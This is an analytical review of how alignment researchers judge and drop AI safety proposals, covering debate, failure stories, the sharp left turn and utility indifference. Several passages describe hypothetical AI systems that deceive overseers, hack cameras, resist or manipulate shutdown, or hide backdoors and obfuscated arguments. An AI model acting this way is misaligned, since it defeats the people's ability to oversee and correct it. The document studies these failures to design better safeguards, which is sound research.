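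Most research has no such deadline, and a neglected idea can still be taken up many years later. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) searched 22 million papers from more than a century of research for ones that went almost unnoticed for years and then became influential. On a graph of each paper's citations per year, they drew a straight line from its first year to its peak year. A paper scored highly if its citations stayed far below that line before rising suddenly.

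All 15 of the highest-scoring papers went largely uncited for at least 46 years, and half of them for 67 years or more. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper behind principal component analysis, now a standard statistical method, began to rise sharply in 2002. The same happened in 1994 to the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete. About 80% of the top 1,000 papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines, so the people who revived an idea were often not the ones who had ignored it. *Kissed by a prince* (Physics Today, 2015) points out that advances in experimental technique revived some of the physics papers. Shelved ideas are supposed to be revived this way, when circumstances change, but nobody had written down what change would make these papers worth revisiting.

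Ke and colleagues conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional, but the extreme cases are rare. *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets* cites an earlier count by Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield, who found that about 1.3 in every 10,000 papers were neglected at first and highly cited later. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports that the chance of revival falls quickly the longer a paper has been in a deep sleep. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told *Nature* in 2015 that a paper without citations after ten years would probably never get any.

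None of these figures gives r, the chance that nobody revives a workable idea in time. Most ignored papers may not deserve revival, and citations are a poor measure of whether an idea works. The studies also cover only published papers, which a stranger can find decades later. An alignment proposal that a colleague talked someone out of before publishing it is much less likely to be revived.

Still, such long sleeps are a problem for a field that may not have much time. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi (2022) put the time available at 5 to 15 years, which means a deadline between 2027 and 2037. The top 15 papers are not typical, because the scoring favours long sleeps, but even the quickest of them took three times as long as Shimi's upper estimate of 15 years.

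Suppose a dropped idea has a 5% chance of being revived each year. Suppose also that the idea was workable, and that nine other independent proposals each have a 5% chance of working, so there is a 63% chance that none of them works. Over 50 years, the chance that nobody revives the idea is 8%, and dropping it lowers the chance of having a workable proposal by about 5 percentage points. Over five years, the chance that nobody revives it is 77%, and the loss is about 49 percentage points.

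If a proposal needs ten years of development and very capable AI is five years away, keeping it wouldn't help. But a short deadline increases the loss from dropping a proposal that could be ready in time only if work on it continues now. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some methods in reserve for this reason. If AI systems start to resist being shut down, for example, developers would benefit from already having a training method that makes such resistance less likely.

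### Salvage value

Shimi thinks even an unworkable proposal can be valuable, although the discussion so far has treated it as worth nothing. He would not bet on any current alignment proposal, but he wanted people to do more work on many of them because solutions to hard problems often include parts of earlier ideas that failed. Copernicus's model of the solar system, for example, at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. A friend of the mathematician Yutaka Taniyama recalled that Taniyama made many mistakes, but mostly in the right direction. A conjecture the two later formulated led to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

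One of Shimi's examples from alignment is "eliciting latent knowledge", the Alignment Research Center's problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers can't check. Shimi disagreed with how the centre had stated the problem and with every proposed solution. But he thought the problem had led to productive discussion by prompting people either to solve it or to explain why it was impossible to solve or didn't capture the field's main problems.

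If Shimi is right, even a correct rejection loses something of value. Suppose an unworkable proposal has a 2% chance of supplying the missing part of a later proposal worth 100. In the portfolio of ten independent proposals, this adds about 1.2 to the average value of keeping a proposal, on top of the 3.2 from the chance that it works as it stands. The 2% is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure.

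A group may be able to get this value without keeping the proposal. In Shimi's example, the benefit came from discussing the problem, and people can discuss an idea that nobody is developing. A group may preserve much of what is useful in a proposal by publishing a careful criticism before dropping it, whereas a quick rejection in a meeting leaves others little to build on.

A commenter on *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, who mostly agreed with Shimi, said that many great ideas had looked like garbage at first, but so had many ideas that really were bad. The commenter asked whether the great ones had any recognisable features at the time. We can't tell from Shimi's examples, because he chose ideas that had proved useful. Estimating how often failed ideas are useful would also require a list of the ones that weren't.

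The same commenter pointed out that a failed scientific idea gets credit for solving any important problem, while an alignment proposal has to help with alignment. If we judge by the history of science in general, we will therefore probably overestimate what can be salvaged from a failed alignment proposal.

Another commenter noted that the field tends to assume its problems have solutions, although mathematicians have sometimes proved that a problem has none. Every proposal in a portfolio shares this assumption. The commenter wanted at least a few people to try to prove that alignment is impossible. A proof would change what everyone else should do, even though it would not supply a working method. Shimi replied that he was open to such work.

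Shimi also ran Refine, an incubator for new alignment ideas at the company Conjecture. It completed one cohort, and *What I Learned Running Refine* explains that no more were planned, partly because pursuing the programme's stated aim in full would have taken more effort. Producing a variety of ideas evidently takes effort, though this doesn't refute the argument for salvage value.

### The costs of keeping too much

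A group with a fixed budget has less to spend on each proposal as it keeps more of them. Suppose each proposal independently has a 5% chance of being workable, and the group can fund either ten fully, which is enough to finish any workable one in time, or twenty at half that level. Funding ten gives a 40.1% chance of at least one success. If a workable proposal with half funding has a 60% chance of being ready in time, funding twenty raises the chance of at least one success to 45.6%. If it has only a 40% chance of being ready, funding twenty lowers the chance of success to 33.2%. Reduced funding may be enough for an idea that one person can check in a month, but probably not for a training method that needs a large team.

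Competition can make the problem worse. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents an economic model in which some duplicated research is justified when results are uncertain, because it raises the chance of success, but competing firms may duplicate too much. AI companies could do the same if each develops its own version of a similar safety method.

A larger portfolio also produces more false positives. If a group applies the test from the running example to five independent proposals, each with a 5% chance of being workable, there is an 18% chance that at least one workable proposal passes and a 39% chance that at least one unworkable proposal does. With ten proposals, these chances rise to 34% and 63%. The extra false positives are most dangerous if a developer trusts them without a stricter test.

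Some false positives may be hard to catch because of how people look for proposals. Machine learning researchers often make measurable progress by trying out new algorithms with little theory to guide them. *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights* warns that doing this in alignment produces "deceptively appealing" proposals, whose flaws remain but are harder to spot. It suggests that proposers state explicitly which part of their idea addresses the main difficulty. The warning also applies to salvaging failed proposals, since a patched version may fix only the flaws that critics happened to notice.

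Shared assumptions also make false positives more dangerous. If three feedback methods all do well on current models, a developer might treat the results as three independent reasons for confidence, even though early deception could defeat all three methods. Dropping some of the proposals that share an assumption reduces this risk and frees up money. It also lowers the chance of success less than dropping the same number of unrelated proposals. In the earlier example, dropping five of ten proposals that share an assumption lowers the chance by 12.1 percentage points, compared with 17.5 points for five of ten independent proposals.

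## How does theoretical criticism sort proposals, and where does it err?

Theoretical criticism means judging a proposal by argument, without testing it. The strongest ground for rejecting a proposal is a proof that it can't work. A plausible story about how it would fail is weaker, and a judgement that it doesn't address the main difficulty is weaker still. A group that hears of a rejection should therefore ask which ground the critic had.

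### Proofs

A proof applies to a real system only if its assumptions fit that system. The research group Dovetail illustrates this with weather forecasting in *How theory can help AI safety*, which describes how theory can provide "disproofs of practicality". The theorems of chaos theory concern abstract mathematical systems, so forecasters also need observations that show what kind of system the weather is and whether the theorems apply to it. With both, they can calculate how quickly errors in a forecast grow, and conclude that they shouldn't try to predict the weather a month ahead.

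The same theory can also show how to avoid chaos. Dovetail points out that changing one property of a chaotic system, such as the viscosity of a fluid, can stop it from being chaotic, and that the mathematics can help find the right range for that property. Unlike the weather, an AI system has a design that developers choose, so an impossibility proof may rule out some designs and leave others open.

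Rice's theorem in computer science, for example, establishes that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem rules out a universal checker, but few alignment proposals need one, so it is less damaging than it looks to proposals that depend on verifying that an AI system is safe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that advanced AI is uncontrollable, accepts that the argument is limited. In a comment on *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), an essay by Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, he notes that researchers don't have to deal with an arbitrary AI and can design one with the safety properties they want.

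Worst-case results about difficulty need the same care. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, yet people often solve particular cases extremely fast. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, a guide that grew out of conversations with Paul Christiano, uses this to remind researchers that when a simplified version of a problem turns out to be impossible, they should go back to the real problem and ask what the simplified version left out.

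A counterexample proves less, because it shows only that a proposal fails on some task. In one counterexample to debate, a dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime when it isn't. The honest debater may learn from a statistical test that the claim is false, but refuting it in the debate would require finding a divisor, which is much harder. Critics have extended the objection to recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people to judge a model's work. Leike replies that people could learn how the statistical test works and accept its result as evidence.

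He concedes that there is a harder version, in which a model has a reliable intuition but can give no evidence for it. In that case he would discard the model's answer and accept the loss. If so, the counterexample narrows the range of tasks the method can supervise. Whether the method is still workable depends on how many important tasks fall outside that range, which the counterexample alone can't show.

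Criticism of alignment proposals is rarely this rigorous. Many researchers' views of AI risk depend on what would happen in the long run if an AI system pursued a slightly wrong version of human values. Dovetail thinks mathematicians can make progress on that question, but says theorem-level support for any answer is "entirely absent" so far.

### Failure stories

A failure story is a plausible account of how a proposal would lead to a misaligned system. In 2021 Christiano described a research method in which he alternates between inventing an algorithm and inventing a story about how it fails. He rules out an algorithm if any plausible story makes it either uncompetitive with less safe methods or "egregiously misaligned", meaning that the AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. The story must be consistent with everything he knows about the world, but it doesn't have to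 be likely.

Christiano's first example is an AI that watches the world through cameras. Its developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions, and ask people to rate the predicted videos. The AI learns to predict the ratings and then searches for actions that lead to highly rated videos. In his failure story, the model comes to understand the world better than the raters do. Some plans involve gaining influence in ways the raters can't see and using it to hack the cameras. A faked video can look better than any real future, so the search selects a plan that produces one.

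The natural fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. Christiano puts several proposals in this family, including debate and his own iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to help train better ones. In his story against the whole family, an AI learns about the physical world through training that searches a huge number of possible models and keeps one that predicts well. This model can also predict things that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer, and those predictions are commercially valuable. But the search was too large to divide into pieces that an assistant or a debater could handle. Developers must use the model to keep up with their competitors, but they have no access to what it knows about things the cameras don't show, and the AI can again hack the cameras unnoticed.

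Imitative generalization tries to avoid this by searching only for models of the world that a person can understand and use to predict the same videos. In Christiano's first story against it, an AI simulates the world atom by atom and reads the video data straight off the simulation. A model that also contained facts about people and objects would be more complicated but predict no better, so the search would not favor including them.

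Christiano then noticed that this story was inconsistent, because the computer would be part of the world it was simulating and would have to simulate itself in full detail. He replaced the atoms with a model that was merely simpler than human concepts, or alien to them, and the proposal faced the same difficulty. After more thought, he judged that this version of the story could probably happen, so he went back to improving or replacing the proposal.

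A critic who checks stories in this way will wrongly reject fewer proposals than one who stops at the first plausible objection. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* warns against discarding an algorithm because of a vague story, and recommends refining the story into a precise statement of why the algorithm fails. The guide applies this to the early proposals for eliciting a model's latent knowledge. The researchers thought one of those proposals had a real chance of working. None of them worked, but the failures showed the researchers where the main difficulties were likely to be.

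Christiano gives several reasons for working this way. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice, so he can get through ideas faster. He can use simple, extreme cases, because an algorithm meant to work in every case must work in those too. The results should also hold up even if future AI looks very different from today's. If every algorithm fails, he hopes to combine the failure stories into an account of why alignment is impossible, which he would count as a second kind of success.

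He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. Partly for that reason, he wanted theory and experiment to run in parallel. Experiments might turn up problems nobody had imagined, or facts that make alignment easier. Even for a very good algorithm, he expected the applied work to cost orders of magnitude more than the theory. He used his method to choose his own work and didn't ask everyone else to drop whatever failed it.

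The method depends heavily on which failure stories count as plausible. One reader pointed out that a generic story fits every proposal: the designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works everywhere else, and then the circumstance arises. Christiano answered that he wants to know why the model would then do something catastrophic, and that he adds details until the story either contradicts itself or seems convincing. He can't fill in every detail, and he agreed that deciding when to stop takes discretion. The reader still felt unable to apply the method. Two careful critics could therefore reject different proposals, and an outsider would struggle to tell which of them was mistaken.

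### Judgements about the main difficulty

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed about a dozen plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He judged most of them by whether they addressed the "sharp left turn", which he describes in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in areas far beyond their training, including areas that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He expects that their alignment won't carry over to these new areas.

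Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, but people later invented birth control. Much of what modern humans can do comes from their culture and textbooks, which developed far faster than their genes. Soares thinks an AI could likewise gain many of its abilities outside the training process meant to align it.

| Plan | Soares's main response |
|---|---|
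| Train AI systems to be truthful | Nobody has explained why truthfulness would survive the turn better than any other goal |
| Elicit latent knowledge | The tool that reads the AI's knowledge may stop understanding it, or go through the same turn |
| Divide AI into narrow services | The services will be too weak to matter, or one of them will contain the whole problem |
| Interpretability | Worth having, but it would have to succeed far beyond its current aims |
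| Natural abstractions, the search for concepts that different minds would share | It would solve a large part of the problem, but he doubts its key hypothesis |

As the last row shows, Soares welcomes the natural abstractions work even though he expects it to fail, because success would address the problem he cares about. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred such plans, and the plans were not too similar, he would start to think the odds were favourable. He objects to many of the other plans because they could achieve their stated goals and still leave that problem unsolved. He is mainly disputing V, the value of success in the testing formula, so a small experiment that showed one of these plans working would not change his mind.

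Most of these judgements rely on the same premise, that there will be a sharp left turn. If there isn't one, the main reason for rejecting most of the plans disappears, so a dozen rejections are not a dozen independent pieces of evidence. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers in the review, replied that his plans don't address the turn much because he thinks it unlikely. Another of the researchers, Richard Ngo, gave Soares's view a probability of around 20%.

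A critic can also err by rejecting a proposal that nobody has made. Soares wrote most of the review as dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers. He warned that he was probably misunderstanding their proposals in important ways, and he had not asked most of them for comments. The researcher who mainly wrote the alignment appendix to a paper on truthful AI replied that training an AI to be truthful was not in itself a plan for solving the central problems. Someone working on the latent knowledge project said that project was not meant to address the sharp left turn. John Wentworth, who leads the natural abstractions work, said Soares was wrong about how he spent most of his time.

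Christiano replied that the arguments were too vague. He would probably agree with Soares if they had examined a range of plausible approaches, seen concretely how each one failed, and then used the sharp left turn to describe what the failures had in common. He thought researchers shouldn't become too pessimistic about a direction until they could see fairly concretely where it was stuck. Wentworth objected that stating the problem faithfully and concretely might itself be the hardest part. In that case, researchers who ignored vague objections would ignore the most important one. His objection is fair, but it could be used equally well to defend any vague criticism, including a mistaken one.

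Later evidence makes a sudden jump seem less likely but doesn't rule one out. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argues that AI progress has been extremely smooth, which should lower confidence in older predictions of disaster. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. But Soares wrote in 2022 that his view didn't predict that people would get much more advance evidence than they already had. If he is right, good behaviour in current models can do little to correct a mistaken rejection of a proposal.

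*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also considers the opposite claim, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision AI systems will have. Developers will partly determine both, so each side could be right about different systems.

### What a worst-case standard rejects

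Christiano's standard rejects any proposal that would fail in some plausible world, including some that would work in the actual one. Even a critic who never made a mistake would produce these false negatives, because they result from the standard itself.

Suppose a proposal could fail in five plausible ways, each with an independent 10% chance of happening, and has no other weaknesses. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The proposal will probably work, but a critic using a worst-case standard rejects it after hearing the first way it could fail.

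That may be the right decision for a developer who is about to rely on the proposal. In the running example, a workable proposal is worth 100 and costs 10 to develop. With a 59% chance of success, using it without further testing is worthwhile on average unless a failure does more than about 120 of additional harm. A developer who expects a failure to cause a catastrophe should not use the proposal, even though it is more likely than not to work.

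The 10% figures also apply only if nothing is looking for the weaknesses. A deceptive AI might look for them, and a flaw that would rarely cause a failure by accident could then cause one every time. Cryptographers also have to plan for opponents, and Christiano compares his failure stories to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers described how someone might learn a secret but did not yet have formal definitions of security.

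The standard is also reasonable for a researcher who is choosing what to work on while others develop the rejected proposals. Christiano loses little by rejecting an algorithm on paper, because he uses the failure story to design the next one. As a rule for the whole field, the standard would be dangerous. Christiano thought there was at least an even chance that no proposal would ever pass. If researchers dropped everything with a plausible failure story, they might have nothing left to offer, and companies would still train models by some method. A developer in that position needs to know which imperfect proposal is least likely to fail, and a critic can't determine that by stopping at the first plausible failure story for each one.

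### The critic as a test

A group can treat a critic's verdict as the result of a test that takes little effort but is unreliable, however the critic reached it. Suppose the critic passes 70% of workable proposals and 30% of unworkable ones, and that 5% of proposals are workable.

| Out of 100 proposals | Workable | Unworkable | Share workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the critic | 3.5 | 28.5 | 10.9% |
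| Rejected by the critic | 1.5 | 66.5 | 2.2% |
| All | 5 | 95 | 5% |

The critic misjudges three in ten workable proposals and three in ten unworkable ones, but its verdicts are still useful. In the running example, a proposal is worth testing if its chance of being workable is at least 4.1%. That chance is well above 4.1% for the 32 survivors and well below it for the 68 rejects, so the group should test the survivors and drop the rejects, even though an average of 1.5 rejects would have worked.

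Testing all 100 proposals would leave the group 65 units better off than testing none. If the critic's opinion is free, testing only the 32 that survive the critic's review would leave it 159.5 units better off, because testing the rejects would lose 94.5. This calculation assumes that the critic and the experiment make their mistakes independently. The gain would be different if they tended to be wrong about the same proposals.

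The critic's verdict changes the decision only when the prior is between about 1.8% and 9.1%. Even the survivors aren't worth testing if the prior is lower than that, and the rejects are also worth testing if it is higher. With a prior of 10%, a reject still has a 4.5% chance of being workable, so a group that thinks one in ten of its proposals would work should test them all, though it may want to start with those the critic liked.

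The value of success matters even more. If a workable proposal is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.4% and the group should test every rejected proposal. To defend a rejection, a critic has to show that the proposal is too unlikely to work to justify the cost of a test.

The average of 1.5 lost proposals can hide a large risk. If a critic's mistakes are unrelated, the number lost will usually be close to the average. But a critic who rejects dozens of proposals because of one premise may lose none of the workable ones if the premise is true and nearly all of them if it is false. A second critic who accepts the same premise would not help much, so it may be better to ask one who rejects it.

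### Argument without experiments

The pass rates in that example are invented. Some researchers doubt that critics who work without experiments could do even that well. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that a chain of reasoning can branch in too many directions for anyone to explore. The premises and steps are also uncertain, and errors accumulate if no data corrects them. If each step has an independent 95% chance of being right, a 20-step argument has a 36% chance of being right throughout.

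This is less of a problem for Christiano than it may seem, because he doesn't claim that his failure stories are likely. Under his standard, a story with a 36% chance of coming true is a good reason to reject a proposal, even though that chance is too low to justify predicting that the proposal will fail. Millidge's objection does apply to anyone who treats Christiano's rejections as predictions, or who relies on a long argument that a proposal is safe.

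Millidge also argues from history that people rarely discover a true theory by thought alone. Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine in 1712 and James Watt greatly improved its efficiency in the 1760s, but the theory of why such engines worked began only with Sadi Carnot in the early nineteenth century. People could have worked out the theory of evolution from simple facts about inheritance that had been available for most of human history, but nobody did until Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace. People may be better at criticism, which only requires finding a flaw in somebody else's idea.

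Millidge also argues that fields without good data tend to split into schools that disagree for decades and settle very little. In such a field, each school would confidently reject the others' proposals, and the rejections would depend mostly on who was judging. To avoid this, he wants researchers to deliberately produce deception and similar behaviour in weak models, where they can study it safely. But he admits that if the lessons don't carry over to more capable systems, and nobody can contain such a system long enough to study it, he is as pessimistic as the theorists.

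In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) defends research that involves no experiments. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of agents, meaning systems that pursue goals. Altair says it is hard even to think of an experiment relevant to his current work. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and building one would be too dangerous. He thinks existing models don't display the phenomenon he studies. He also thinks researchers already have enough information about agents but don't yet understand it. He compares the field to the theory of computation, since people worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer.

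An anonymous commenter replied that humans and current AI models can both be studied. If a theory of agents explains nothing about either, the commenter saw little reason to trust it about the first powerful AI systems. The commenter also thought the comparison with computation was biased, because people remember the mathematics that proved useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. They added that computation may be unusually easy to formalise. Another commenter answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that Galileo and Einstein reached some of their most important ideas through thought experiments.

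Altair replied that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality and that he intends his theory to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years, he did not yet have a theory ready to test. That is reasonable for somebody still developing concepts. It would be a weak basis for rejecting other people's proposals, but Altair doesn't use it that way. He describes agent foundations as one of many jobs that AI safety needs and says that experiments on existing models are useful for other questions.

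His work also poses a problem for people who want to judge every proposal by experiment. A funder who dropped every proposal that couldn't be tested on current models would drop agent foundations without finding out whether it was workable, so a purely experimental filter can also reject workable ideas.

### Is a proposal easier to judge than to invent?

Theoretical criticism saves effort only if judging a proposal takes less work than developing it. Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields, and probably in alignment research too. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never have played in, and buyers can compare phones they could never have designed. He admits some exceptions. For example, encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard.

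His best evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which had separate committees review the same papers. Writing a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours, by his estimate, and reviewing it takes about 12 hours in total. The committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% of decisions to accept the papers with the highest ratings.

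Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, so 77% agreement is a modest improvement on chance. At that acceptance rate and level of agreement, each committee would reject 46% of the papers the other accepted. The committees could also agree and be wrong, because they can share a prejudice. Based on these figures, reviewers seem to recognise outstanding work fairly reliably and to be much less consistent about the rest. This matters for alignment because a workable but unfamiliar proposal may not look outstanding at first.

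Wentworth disputed Leike's principle in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of Leike's 2022 essays. Leike wanted to build AI systems that do alignment research, with people checking the results. Wentworth objected that a system trained to produce work that looks good to a reviewer will also learn to fool the reviewer. In his view, evaluation is easy in mathematics and physics because researchers there have robust definitions of what they study, which alignment researchers lack. He added that far more documents look like good alignment proposals than actually are good ones.

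Christiano replied that the same count applies to documents written by people. He agreed that recognising good work can be hard, but not that it is as hard as producing it. Even in cryptography, where people often make mistakes, he thought it was clearly easier to recognise a good system than to invent one. Another commenter was less sure, because cryptographers spent years learning which attacks to look for before anyone could judge a cipher such as AES, a widely used encryption standard. The commenter guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning about those attacks. Wentworth later wrote in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that most of his disagreement with Christiano came from their different views on how easy it is to verify a solution.

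Part of this dispute applies only to proposals written by AI systems. Another commenter observed that researchers' own proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected them for their ability to fool a reviewer. A critic who is good enough for human proposals may therefore be much less reliable with proposals from an AI system trained to win approval. Leike acknowledges that adversarial work may be much harder to evaluate. For example, a malicious system could hide a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it.

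In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating alignment research that resembles ordinary science. He is more worried about conceptual research that resembles philosophy or futurism, which is harder to evaluate and where people's track record looks worse. Much of the argument about which proposals to drop is conceptual in this way, so a group should trust a critic less on whether a sharp left turn will happen than on whether a particular counterexample is valid.

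Both sides in this dispute worry mainly about false positives. In the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike writes that precision, the share of accepted proposals that are good, matters much more than recall, the share of good proposals that get accepted. If a strict reviewer rejected many good proposals, Leike would use more computing power to generate others. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 proposals are workable, and a reviewer accepts 10% of the workable ones and 0.5% of the rest. The reviewer then accepts about ten proposals, and about half of those would work. The other 45 workable proposals are rejected, but this may not matter if one success is enough and another thousand proposals are easy to produce.

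Generating more proposals makes up for the reviewer's mistakes if those mistakes are random. It doesn't help if the reviewer always rejects a certain kind of proposal, perhaps because it conflicts with a premise about how AI will develop, since the reviewer will reject any new proposals of that kind too.

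## How often have advance judgements been wrong?

The critic who passed 70% of workable proposals was hypothetical, and nobody has measured a real critic's pass rates. The available evidence comes from the histories of a few well-known objections and from studies, mostly outside alignment, that compared many early judgements with later results.

### Debate and the obfuscated-arguments objection

In recursive debate, one AI system splits its claim into subclaims and its opponent picks one to challenge. They repeat this until a person can easily judge what is left. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proved that a judge with limited computing power could use debate to settle much harder problems than it could solve alone. Their proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power.

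In 2020 Beth Barnes, Christiano and their collaborators reported that in trial debates between people, a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, one with an error that neither side could locate. The prime-number counterexample to debate works this way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the dishonest debater argues that a composite number is prime by dividing the possible divisors into ranges and claiming that no range contains an actual divisor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which.

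The trick also works for claims that aren't about numbers. To defend a false claim F, a debater can pick a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't say which. The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false, so a judge who checks a few at random will probably find nothing wrong, much as they would with a long honest argument.

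Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and they believed that many important decisions rest on arguments too large or fragile to check like this. But they called the problem a possible limit on what debate could do, and other researchers kept working on it instead of abandoning debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things that debate still needs.

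In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by removing the recursion, but the debaters then had to write out their entire argument. Their 2025 proposal, prover-estimator debate, brings the recursion back. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from that subclaim. She gains points if she is right, and a person judges the final subclaim.

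If Alice has hidden one error among ten subclaims and neither of them knows where it is, Bob no longer has to find it. He can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice can earn a lot only by pointing to an estimate that is badly wrong, and she doesn't know which one that is.

The repair assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim in an honest argument, and that Bob has roughly the same knowledge as Alice and somewhat more computing power. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and only if training leads both systems to the right strategies. Honest arguments must also be *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of changing.

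Suppose a debater claims that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100. If Alice has only unstable arguments, Bob can defeat her whether she is lying or telling the truth.

Theory can also mislead people in a proposal's favour. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of work on a debate protocol, Barnes praised the mathematics but said it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. Her question had been how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge can always stay safe by rejecting both. Irving agreed with her assessment. The first version of the main theorem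 also contained an error in the definition of stability, which three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed.

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), makes the remaining limit clearer. Alice also states whether each subclaim is true. Bob can win by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion. If Alice's original claim is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of picking a subclaim she has answered wrongly.

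For example, suppose a debate has three levels, with 99 subclaims at each split. Checking everything would take 970,299 human judgements. If ρ is 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so 293 debates are enough to expose it with 99% probability. But if Alice's conclusion at each level depends on a bare majority of 50 out of 99 subclaims, one mistake could overturn it, so ρ is 50 and the guaranteed chance per debate falls to 1 in 125,000.

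Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it learns about human judgement only by asking people for answers. Under that assumption, the 2020 objection is correct about arguments that a single wrong step can overturn. But it would not have justified dropping debate altogether, because many arguments from evidence can withstand a single wrong step.

No one yet knows whether the repaired version works in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models to use prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in their main run, and the prover barely changed. They did not consider this a refutation, and they never tested arguments with deliberately hidden errors. It is therefore too early to say whether dropping debate in 2020 would have been a false negative, though the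 field would have missed what it has since learned about which arguments debate can check.

### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI system in a building wired with explosives, and a guard ready to set them off if the system turned on people. A capable system would try to gain control of the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the system indifferent to whether the explosives go off, so it would have no reason to interfere.

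Five years later he helped to write the main criticism of the idea, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). The paper sets five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Any new agents it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

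Simply rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't work. If the reward is too small, the agent will try to protect the button from being pressed, and if it is too large, the agent will try to get it pressed. Utility indifference adjusts the reward to balance the two cases. If U<sub>N</sub> is the agent's normal utility and U<sub>S</sub> is its utility for shutting down properly, then pressing the button gives it U<sub>S</sub> plus a correction

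f = E[U<sub>N</sub> | button not pressed] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | button pressed]

The agent then expects the same total either way, so it won't pay anything to change the chance that someone presses the button.

Soares and colleagues proved that the correction creates other problems. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery. If the machines ignore the button, U<sub>S</sub> falls, but the correction rises by the same amount. So the agent won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when they should.

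The agent also has an incentive to make sure the button is pressed when it gets bad news. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects a utility of 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The correction makes the agent value its options as if the button will stay unpressed, and with the arm in place, that happens only when the coin lands heads. The agent therefore values building the arm at 10, although the arm has no effect on the coin. For the same reason, it would remove an arm that pressed the button on heads.

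Soares and colleagues thought that a different kind of reasoning might fix the coin problem, but that the machinery problem was harder. They suspected that no simple combination of this form would meet all their requirements. An approach's failure to produce agents that accept correction also seemed to them sufficient reason to give up on it.

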